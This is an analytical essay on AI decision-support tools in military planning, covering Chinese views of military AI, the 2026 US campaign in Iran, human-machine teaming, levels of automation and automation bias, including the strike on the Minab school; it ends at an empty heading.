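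The fourth premise depends on the opponent, and the opponent American planners discuss most is China. Chinese doctrine describes military modernisation as three overlapping phases: mechanisation, "informatization" (using networks and data) and "intelligentization" (using AI and related technologies). According to Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, PLA writers expect "human-machine collaborative decision making" to become normal in the last phase, with AI and officers complementing each other.

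The PLA has published no official guidance on how it would fight such a war, so outsiders rely on articles and purchasing documents. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests to suppliers from 2023 and 2024. Some were for software to forecast world events, support targeting and coordinate forces across domains. Many contracts were small and ran for only three to six months, which suggests experiments more than finished systems. Probasco and colleagues also report that the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officers.

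Chinese specialists are less confident about military AI than the slogan "intelligentization" suggests. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) analysed 59 Chinese-language articles from 2020 to 2022 that discussed obstacles to military AI. Most of the writers thought the United States was ahead. They worried that China lacked combat data because it had not fought a war for more than forty years, and some complained that units still kept records on paper. Many doubted that officers would trust recommendations they could not explain. PLA Daily also warned in 2021 that AI is full of "black boxes" and that risks grow with a machine's autonomy. These articles predate recent advances in language models, but the concerns about combat data and trust apply whichever model is used.

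Officially, China also insists on human control. Tencent News' *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* ("Military uses of AI should be led by people and kept from getting out of control") carries a defence ministry statement from March 2026. In it, spokesman Jiang Bin answered a question about Iran by warning against letting AI influence decisions in war too much. This position is compatible with buying decision-support software, but the statement was also a criticism of the United States and is weak evidence of what Chinese headquarters do.

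### When both sides speed up

If China and the United States both adopt AI planning tools, each may cancel the other's advantage. For example, if both cut their decision cycles from 60 minutes to 42, neither gains on the other, and each has 18 fewer minutes before the other's next move. American advocates can reply that even a temporary lead could decide a short war. Some benefits, such as rescuing a pilot before dawn, also don't depend on the opponent's speed.

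The shared acceleration matters most in a crisis. Suppose a radar wrongly reports an attack and the staff need 45 minutes to discover the error. With the 60-minute cycle in the table, the retaliating aircraft have been flying for five minutes by then and the commander can recall them, but with the 42-minute cycle they drop their bombs three minutes before the staff find the error.

The commander could use the faster planning to hold the aircraft on the ground for another 18 minutes, but would need to be confident that the other side would wait too. PLA Daily (2020) argued that AI leaves an opponent less time to respond, which makes striking first more tempting and threatens strategic stability. It described the race to adopt military AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side fears falling behind and so accepts risks that both would be better off avoiding.

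Most of the writers Bresnick studied shared the concern about pre-emptive strikes and escalation but still favoured developing the technology. CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* reports that some Chinese writers also expect cheap robotic systems to make war more likely by reducing its casualties and expense. None of this is experimental evidence. The section on escalation covers crisis simulations with language models.

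An opponent can also make speed less useful without matching it. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a clever adversary to change the problem the AI has learned to solve, for instance by attacking the cohesion of an alliance. The war may then become longer and less decisive. According to another article in the same 2021 issue of PLA Daily, Yugoslav forces in Kosovo hid in mountains and forests and kept more than 80 per cent of their fighting strength through 78 days of NATO bombing, although the newspaper also reports that the OODA cycle in that war had fallen from three days to three hours.

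張's *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, published in a Taiwanese navy journal, warns that faster Chinese decisions could leave Taiwan's commanders behind. It recommends using deception and interference against Chinese AI and giving Taiwan's commanders their own decision aids. Opponents are therefore already planning to cancel the gain from faster decisions, although outsiders cannot tell how well they would succeed.

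### A thousand targets on the first day

The US campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is the hardest case for anyone who doubts that deciding faster wins. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026). A press report carried in OODA Loop's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to U.S. campaign in Iran* linked this pace to Maven and Claude. Within about 57 hours, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced local air superiority.

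Lopez (2026), in *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*, quotes Caine as calling the campaign the result of "months, and in some cases, years, of deliberate planning" against these targets. The military spent 30 days moving ships, aircraft and munitions into the region, and the opening salvos then hit hundreds of targets that planners had chosen in advance. Maven may have helped prepare and update the target list, but the first day's total does not measure how many decisions people and software made that day.

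Later totals allow a rough estimate of how the pace changed. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) gives about 6,000 targets, and its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) gives more than 11,000. Klare reports a White House total of more than 13,000 after 38 days.

| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | More than 1,000 | More than 1,000 |
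| Days 2–13 | About 5,000 | About 420 |
| Days 14–29 | About 5,000 | About 310 |
| Days 30–38 | About 2,000 | About 220 |

The daily average fell in each period. If decision speed had determined the average, it should have held steady or risen as staff gained practice. A prepared target list running out would explain the fall, but so would a shortage of munitions or of targets worth hitting. The later weeks may be better evidence for Maven than the first day, because planners had to find new targets and reassess damaged ones during the war. However, the public totals do not separate new targets from those on the original list.

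Chinese officers have also studied the campaign. China Military Online's *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型*, a PLA Daily article from October 2026 about Maven's role in the US military's shift to AI, says the system cut the time from detection to strike to minutes in Iran. Its accounts of Maven in combat cite foreign media, so it adds little independent confirmation. It also warns that in intense fighting, Maven may produce so much output that it overloads commanders and makes their decisions less efficient.

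Like the earlier claims about Maven, the official totals don't include a separate count of wrong targets. They count every strike as one target, including any on the wrong building, and one of the buildings hit on the first day was a primary school in Minab. To judge whether the decisions were better, an investigator would need to know how many targets were wrong, how much the rest mattered, and what the same staff would have struck with slower tools.

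## Human-machine teaming: dividing the work

A headquarters that buys planning software must decide which jobs to give it and which to leave to officers. People and software that share a task and succeed or fail together are usually called a human-machine team. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies study written to advise the US Air Force, identifies interdependence as the defining feature of a team, whose members have different roles and must coordinate to finish the task.

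In a human-machine team, each side's next step depends on the other's last one. For example, a planner tells the software that the jamming will stop at 0303. The software proposes an earlier take-off and shows that the tanker would then arrive late, so she calls the tanker squadron and comes back with a new time. When she uses a tool such as a fuel calculator, she enters a distance, reads the answer and does everything else herself. When an operator supervises an automatic process, such as a radar's tracking program, the program follows every aircraft unprompted while the operator sets its limits, watches for trouble and steps in when two tracks merge. By these definitions, a program that lists ten options and waits for a choice is closer to a tool than to a teammate.

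Some researchers dislike the word "team". The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that it implies a helpful colleague that designers cannot deliver, and he prefers terms such as "supertools", which make clear that humans are in charge. The committee replied that calling software a teammate does not give it equal authority, and that the word draws attention to what the software would have to do to deserve it. It conceded that the AI of the time fell well short.

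Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, wants officers to treat software agents as subordinates that receive a commander's intent and qualify on real tasks. His own example is a hobby project in which dozens of agents on home computers in his Maryland basement have orders to buy underpriced AI hardware before scalpers do. The main risk there is a bad purchase. Nichols accepts that an order does not make an agent answerable, as it would a person, so the human commander has to own all the risk.

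### Ten levels of automation

In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published the standard scheme for dividing a task between human and machine. They split the task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. For choosing and acting, they used a ten-level scale that runs roughly as follows.

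| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
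| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without the person |

Data-fusion software automates much of the first two stages. A ranked menu of ten courses of action belongs at level 3 for the decision, and the action stays manual if an officer has to write and send the order. The level of automation can rise without any change to the planning algorithm. Ranking pulls the menu towards level 4 because the top option is in effect a suggestion, and an officer who has time to read only that option is already working at level 4. Adding a button that sends the chosen order moves the system to level 5, and adding a countdown beside the button would move it to level 6.

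Critics quoted by the National Academies say that such scales treat people and machines as interchangeable and fix the division of work in advance. Defenders answer that the level can change during an operation, and that designers have to choose one anyway. But the scale leaves out whether the person at level 5 is in any position to withhold approval, which matters a great deal in a headquarters.

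### "In the loop" and "on the loop"

A person is "in the loop" if nothing happens until they approve it, and "on the loop" if the system acts by itself while they watch and can intervene. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds "over the loop", for people who set objectives and review overall performance. It rates in-the-loop control as the strongest and slowest of the three, and warns that approval becomes rubber-stamping as the number of decisions grows.

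If recommendations arrive every 20 seconds and a battle manager needs two minutes to check each one, she can properly examine only one in six. She may still approve them all and be "in the loop" for every one. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites accounts by Human Rights Watch and the journalist Yuval Abraham of officers in a real conflict who approved an AI system's targets after checks as short as 20 seconds, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic.

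Besides more time, she also needs information, such as the drone's recording of the transmitter, and the authority to refuse without her superiors treating the refusal as a delay. According to the National Academies, a NATO working group set five conditions for meaningful control. The person must have freedom of choice, be able to change what the system does, have time to do so, understand the situation, and be able to predict how the system will behave. Someone on the loop must also first notice that something is wrong, usually while busy with another job.

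These conditions slow decisions. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) accepts that direct control of every action cancels the advantage of a fast decision cycle, and proposes that commanders delegate local execution to machines instead. Commanders then have to use their judgement when they set the limits of the delegation, before anyone knows what situations the machine will face.

American policy does not specify how much human judgement is enough. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* says the government regards "appropriate" as a flexible term, with no fixed level for every case. The directive also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so a program that recommends a strike but cannot launch one appears to fall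 outside it. A Senate defence bill would apply the same phrase to AI that plans attacks, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported, before the bill had reached the Senate floor, that the text did not explain what such judgement would look like. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Australia's coalition partners use three different policy wordings, so officers in the same allied headquarters may apply different standards to the same plan.

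### Beating both the person and the machine

Even if a person has the time, information and authority, their involvement may make the result worse. Researchers test for this by checking for complementarity, which means the team performs better than either the person or the machine alone.

Suppose an officer correctly judges whether a transmitter is a jammer in 80 per cent of cases, a program does so in 90 per cent, and their errors are independent.

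| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Officer right | 72% | 8% |
| Officer wrong | 18% | 2% |

If the officer accepts the program's answer 90 per cent of the time, regardless of its merit, and otherwise uses her own, the team is right in

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.89

or 89 per cent of cases. That beats the officer alone but is worse than the program alone. If she always picked the right answer whenever either of them had it, the team would fail only when both were wrong:

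1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.98

Her choice matters only in the 26 per cent of cases where the two disagree. Let *r* be the share of cases in which she overrides the program when she is right and it is wrong, and *s* the share in which she overrides it when it is right and she is wrong. The team beats the program if

0.72 + 0.18(1 − s) + 0.08r > 0.90, or r > 2.25s

She therefore has to be at least two and a quarter times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. If she overrides half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones, the team reaches 92 per cent. She has to be fairly good at telling when to distrust the program, but she doesn't have to be better than it overall.

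It is generous to assume that the officer's errors are independent of the program's. The National Academies warn that people cannot serve as "independent adjudicators" of AI advice, because the advice affects their own judgement. The officer and the program may also be relying on the same faulty map. If she were wrong every time the program was, even perfect selection between their answers would give only 90 per cent, and her review would add nothing. She can keep some independence by writing down her own answer before she sees the program's, or by calling the electronic-warfare cell, which may have information the program lacks.

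### Two meta-analyses

Most human-AI teams in published experiments have not outperformed the better of the person or the AI working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences as Hedges' *g*, which is expressed in standard deviations so that experiments with different scoring can be compared. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

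The average combines two opposite results. The combination beat both people and the AI by 0.46 when people were the better of the two, but fell 0.54 below the AI when the AI was better. One experiment in the sample used the same design and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 and the two together 69. In identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 and the two together 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to ignore the AI.

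The type of task also mattered. Teams showed a loss when they chose among fixed options (−0.27) and an apparent gain when they created something (+0.19), although the gain rested on only 34 results and could have been chance. An officer who picks from a ranked menu of plans is choosing among fixed options, so these results are a weak reason to build planning tools that let the officer and the software create a plan together.

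These experiments mostly predate modern language models. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI. It includes 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. As before, people with AI beat people alone, this time by 0.53. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The margins of error overlap with those from 2024, so it is unclear whether the shortfall has grown.

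The update does strengthen the case for dividing the work. In 2024, only three experiments had assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, too few to show a clear effect. In the new set, teams that divided the work did better on both comparisons, but the researchers warn that other features of those experiments may explain the correlation. Still, the result fits the diversion problem described earlier, where a solver is better at the arithmetic and an officer is better placed to check for omissions, such as the jamming schedule.

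This evidence does not show that software should replace officers wherever it scores higher. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that outperforming the person alone is a useful standard for a human-machine team where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, as they may when a plan involves killing people. An average score also counts every error equally, so it can fall from 90 to 89 per cent even when an officer's intervention prevents a far more serious error, such as a strike on a school.

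### The comparison the Air Force has not published

The Air Force sprints have run only parts of this test. DASH-1 tested whether software helps people but not the reverse, and DASH-3 did not test people and software working together.

If the DASH-3 rates of valid plans, 97 per cent for the best tool and 48 per cent for the crews, applied to the same problems with independent errors, only the crew's plan would be valid in 1.4 per cent of cases and only the software's in 50 per cent. To improve on the software by substituting their own plans, crews would have to be about 35 times as likely to substitute when only their plan was valid as when only the software's was. They could also improve on the software by repairing a bad plan or choosing another from the menu.

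The StarCraft II tests of COA-GPT came closer to a full comparison, because they covered the model alone, the model with human advice, and a human expert. But the advice was scripted, and the expert fought the battle by hand instead of writing a plan for it.

A proper trial would need three sets of plans for equivalent problems: one from crews alone, one from software alone and one from crews using the software. To collect the software-alone set, the Air Force would only have to save the software's top-ranked plan for each problem before an officer changed it.

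### Officers who have never built a plan

Officers learn to spot bad plans partly by writing plans themselves. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discussed industrial plants and gave some examples from aircraft cockpits, explained how automation can weaken this kind of skill. Designers automate a job because they regard people as unreliable, then leave people to monitor the machine and do the parts that could not be automated. Operators lose skill through lack of practice, yet they have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

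Knowledge also depends on practice. People learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and Bainbridge doubted that they would remember much from classroom teaching alone. They also need to know what the process is doing at the moment. Plant operators who worked by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. A battle manager whose software fails in the middle of a rescue does not have that time to prepare.

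The loss of planning skills takes years to appear. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Most officers who now check software's plans learned to write their own. A lieutenant who joins in 2026 and only picks from plans the software generates may be a major approving such plans in 2036. If one leaves out a tanker, she may not notice, because she has never arranged one herself. The National Academies add that such skill losses would hurt most if a cyberattack disabled the computers or an enemy did something the software could not handle.

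It is unclear how far this applies to military planning. An officer comparing plans has more to think about than an operator watching a steady dial, and the experiments in *AutoAnalysis* do not show how working with AI affects skills over time.

Advocates reply that the software removes drudgery and leaves officers more time for judgement. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, describe planners who reconcile and reformat spreadsheets by hand. They argue that AI should condense this data so that each level of command sees only what it needs, but warn that the same view of the battlefield may tempt senior commanders to interfere in every small decision.

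Delaporte (2026), in *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement*, makes the stronger claim that the tools can teach. A junior officer could try several manoeuvres in minutes and ask the software what supplies each would need. Delaporte suggests this could help forces prepare for the supply and repair problems that French exercises such as ORION 26 already include. She cites a November 2025 wargame at the US Army's staff college, where organisers reported that novice planners considered more options and used doctrine in greater depth because of AI. She gives no scores, and she warns that inexperienced users are the most likely to become dependent on the tools.

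The argument that automation frees officers to exercise judgement is convincing for some work, such as copying coordinates from one screen to another, which doesn't make anyone a better commander. Calculating whether helicopters have enough fuel to return is also tedious, but it teaches planners how distance, weight and weather limit a mission. Officers who lack that understanding have less judgement to apply in the time automation saves. Whether a junior officer learns anything from ten generated plans probably depends on whether she has to defend her choice and find the faults in the other nine.

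### Advice for designers and commanders

The National Academies recommend using AI first to gather and integrate information, where it is least likely to leave people out of touch with events. AI advice on decisions can help if people can easily see what it is based on. Automating a whole function, from data to action, carries the greatest risk because of the lumberjack effect, in which more automation improves results when it works but makes them worse when it fails.

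To keep their skills, people should regularly do the work by hand. The committee cites experiments in which periods of manual work improved people's engagement and helped them retain skills. Bainbridge had suggested a period of hands-on control in every shift. A planning staff could draft one plan a week without the software and then compare it with the software's version. Commanders could also let operators set the level of automation. In the limited research so far, this has generally worked better than letting the system set it, although a busy operator may not have time to change it.

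The committee proposes dividing the time needed to resolve an uncertainty by the time available, a measure that a headquarters could adopt at once, and wants the ratio to be far below 1. If it takes 12 minutes to establish whether a transmitter is a jammer and the helicopters reach the ridge in 15, the ratio is 0.8 and three minutes remain for everything else. Producing the plan faster would not reduce the 12 minutes needed to check the transmitter.

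Staff need a practical way to reject AI output, as well as permission to do so. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) recommends that staff be able to reject an output without disrupting the rest of the work, and that no output trigger the use of force by itself. If accepting a plan takes one click and rejecting it means retyping a forty-line order, a tired officer will accept the plan. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes training reviewers on cases where the machine is known to be wrong, and making sure that overriding it does not harm their careers when superiors are counting how much they produce.

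The committee also judged that AI would remain inadequate on its own in most novel situations for the foreseeable future. That judgement predates the current generation of language models and needs to be tested again. The committee's advice about people has held up better because it draws on decades of research into how people monitor machines. But the committee found no model that could predict how well a given division of work would perform, so each headquarters still has to test its own arrangement with its own officers and measure the result.

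## Automation bias: accepting a wrong recommendation

An officer improves on a program's answers only if she overrides the wrong ones much more often than the right ones. Automation bias makes this harder. It is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, without adequate checking. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a CSET study, describes two kinds of mistake it causes: errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice from the machine, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine did not alert them.

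In the rescue, the software might label a village's telephone mast as a jammer. A battle manager who approves an attack on the mast without looking at the drone's recording makes an error of commission. If the software leaves a real jammer off the map and she sends the helicopters past it without looking at the recording, she makes an error of omission. Omissions are harder to notice because nothing on the screen prompts her to check.

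### Trust, complacency, haste and bad data

An officer can approve a wrong recommendation without automation bias. She may have good reason to trust a program that was right in 97 of the last 100 similar cases. Even if she checks its plans as carefully as the stakes require, she will occasionally approve a bad one. An investigator therefore has to find out what she could have checked and why she didn't check it.

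Complacency means that a person stops watching a system because it seems reliable. In 2016, Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, wrote that Autopilot had made him so comfortable that he missed exits while busy with calls and email. Complacency often leads to omissions. Automation bias can occur without complacency, when a person watches a screen attentively but still gives its answer more weight than a colleague's report to the contrary.

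Under time pressure, even an officer who distrusts the software may approve a plan without checking it, and the remedy is more time or fewer plans. If the data is bad, a careful officer working from paper files would reach the same wrong answer as the software. These causes can also combine. For example, an officer who would have noticed the date on an old photograph may not look for it when the building appears as a neat symbol on a map.

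One test for automation bias is to imagine the same advice coming from a junior analyst. If, with the same time and information, the officer would have checked the analyst's work more carefully, she is probably trusting the machine too much.

### Why people stop checking

People check automation less when it has a good record. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has checked two hundred good plans in a row has learned to see checking as a waste of time.

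Having too much to do has a similar effect, and so does having too little. *The military’s fabled ‘human in the loop’ for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion article in Military Times, argues that nobody can concentrate on a job that consists mostly of doing nothing. At the other extreme, the crew of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, faced so many warnings at once that they did not recognise a stall, although the computer was announcing it.

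Ranked lists probably make automation bias worse. An officer given ten ranked courses of action may only check the first for faults, instead of asking what the force should do, as she would if she started with a blank map. She is then unlikely to think of an option that isn't on the list. This is an inference, since the experiments described below tested single recommendations.

Responsibility also becomes diffuse when several people review the same plan. If three reviewers each catch 60 per cent of bad plans and work independently, only 0.4³, or about 6 per cent, get past all three. If two of them sign without checking because they assume the third has checked, 40 per cent get through, even though the file still carries three signatures.

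### Thirty bad plans in a thousand

The best tool in the third Air Force sprint produced valid recommendations 97 per cent of the time. At that rate, 30 of every 1,000 recommendations would be invalid, and how many of those were accepted would depend on the reviewers.

| Valid recommendations | Bad ones in 1,000 | Approved if reviewers catch 60% | Approved if reviewers catch 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
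| 97% | 30 | 12 | 24 |
| 90% | 100 | 40 | 80 |
| 70% | 300 | 120 | 240 |

A more accurate program may therefore not reduce the number of bad plans that reach the force. Suppose a program is right 90 per cent of the time, and its reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors because they see errors often and stay alert. They approve 20 bad plans in every 1,000 the program produces. If an upgrade makes the program right 97 per cent of the time, but the reviewers relax and catch only 20 per cent of the errors, they approve 24. The upgrade reduces the number of bad plans approved only if the reviewers catch more than a third of the errors.

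"Bad" here covers everything from a plan that wastes fuel to one that kills the wrong people. The totals therefore do not measure harm, but they grow with the number of plans a headquarters approves.

### An aircraft test for 9,000 people

The largest experiment on automation bias in a military task tested the general public. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) surveyed about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail.

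After five practice rounds with feedback, participants played ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described this source as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

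People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate depended on their prior knowledge and use of AI. After adjusting for other differences, Horowitz and Kahn estimated that the rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. They compared this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

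The experiment is better evidence of who relies on AI than of who relies on it too much, because the rate of changed answers includes switches to correct answers. Participants also had good reason to take advice. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely above the 2.5 expected from random guessing. The program had reportedly been tested extensively, and participants had no way of knowing that its advice was right only about half the time.

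### 236 cadets at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds and the public in 9.0 per cent, but both figures also count rounds in which the AI was right. For the rounds with wrong advice, the researchers' adjusted estimates are about 8 per cent for the cadets and 18 per cent for the public, so the cadets were still less than half as likely to follow it.

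The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice rounds right against the other group's 52 per cent, and the two surveys took place three years apart. The gap in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and background in AI. This is consistent with a benefit from military education, but the experiment did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones, and West Point selects its students, so the cadets may have differed from the other group before their training.

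Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 per cent of the time, but that figure is probably too high. If accurate, it would make distrust a much bigger problem than automation bias. The analysis seems to count nearly all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which correct advice matched the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to change. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so there should have been about 524 such rounds, and the analysis includes 516.

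The cadets paid more attention than the public to how much the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when it was described as "extensively" tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the public. The cadets' habit is a good one if the description is accurate, but it also means that an exaggerated test result could mislead a well-trained officer more than an untrained one.

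The test covered only errors of commission, because participants had no chance to find something the AI had missed. The researchers call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and they recommend further experiments with non-commissioned officers and with mid- and late-career officers. These groups would check plans in a headquarters, and checking a plan takes much longer than checking the shape of a wing.

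### Patriot and Aegis

In a study for CSET, Kahn and colleagues compare the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis air-defence systems to show how an organisation can encourage or discourage automation bias. Both systems use radar to track aircraft and missiles, and both can run under manual control or fire automatically while a person watches and can stop them.

The Army preferred speed, and its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because a crew has very little time to stop a ballistic missile. Critics said that training consisted of rote drills and gave crews little practice in judgement. Crews had also learned to trust the system because of its success in the 1991 Gulf War. Major General Michael Vane, quoted in Breaking Defense, described their work as nearly 24 hours of boredom followed by "one minute of panic".

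During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement of a track it had misidentified, so having a human in the loop gave no protection. A 2005 Defense Science Board review also blamed the displays, software and operating procedures, so automation bias was one cause among several.

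The Navy gave people a larger role in its Aegis system. Several qualified sailors identify each radar track on an Aegis ship, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. In 1988, however, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported a descending military one. They rejected or misread a correct output, which is roughly the opposite of automation bias.

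The comparison shows that two services can use similar machines very differently. It cannot establish which approach is safer, because it covers only a few accidents in different wars and does not account for how often each system was in action. Some of the evidence about the Navy also comes from a 1991 training manual, published three years after the shootdown, so it is a poor guide to how the Vincennes crew had trained. The manual warns that the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft may be faulty, yet it also tells sailors that if time is short and no correct reply arrives, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy".

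### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the south of the country. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). Iranian state media put the total at 182, according to KEYT.

There is little doubt that the missiles were American. By March, a preliminary inquiry had found the United States at fault, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. In May, Admiral Cooper of Central Command testified that the strike "correlated" with an American attack. AP (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame or released the Pentagon's findings.

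In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike and that the strike was a war crime (Geo News, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). The mission called it an indiscriminate attack. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would require, and the finding does not depend on whether software played a part.

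It is also well established that the target data were old. American databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that new separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016 and that a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. Evidence of a change had been available for about nine years.

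The dispute is over why nobody acted on it. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published in March, Albergotti (2026) blamed the people who compile target lists years before a war. Former military officials told him that the site was probably on such a list and that reviewers would have checked it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Reviewers who noticed anything odd could have asked for a computer comparison of old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because even an internet search could have revealed the school. His sources described how the process usually works, which is weaker evidence than the records for this target.

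A later account fits this explanation. According to a Los Angeles Times report cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years before the strike and left a note, but others missed it and the military's systems did not share the information.

In September, Bloomberg reported a new cause, citing officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises their findings as saying that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI all "contributed". A French account, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, also lists excessive use of the Maven Smart System as one contributing factor. Both headlines present AI as the main cause, but the findings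 they report describe it only as one of several.

Maven's role is still in dispute. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Pentagon officials insist that Maven does not select targets independently. Both statements could be true if people had put the site on a list and Maven later recommended it from that list. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but that does not rule out automation bias, since it affects decisions made by humans.

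To decide whether this was automation bias, investigators would need to know what the reviewers had in front of them.

| What the last reviewers did | Main failure |
|---|---|
| Saw only the old military label and had no access to newer evidence | Bad data |
| Had newer images but no time to open them | Time pressure |
| Had the images and the time, but approved Maven's recommendation without looking | Automation bias, by commission |
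| Did not check the age of the record because Maven showed no warning | Automation bias, by omission |

The public evidence most strongly supports bad data as the explanation. The officials' use of the word "overreliance" also suggests one of the two kinds of automation bias, but the published summaries do not describe what the reviewers saw or how long they had.

Other explanations have little to do with software. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Hegseth had drastically scaled back a Pentagon office that Congress created to prevent the accidental targeting of civilians. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan, one that hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, and another that killed ten civilians in 2021. American forces were making such mistakes before Maven could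 recommend targets in this way.

The full inquiry might show how much each cause mattered, but it was still unpublished in late October. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that military leaders had held off on ordering the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. An official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of potential missteps.

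### A warning that may not appear

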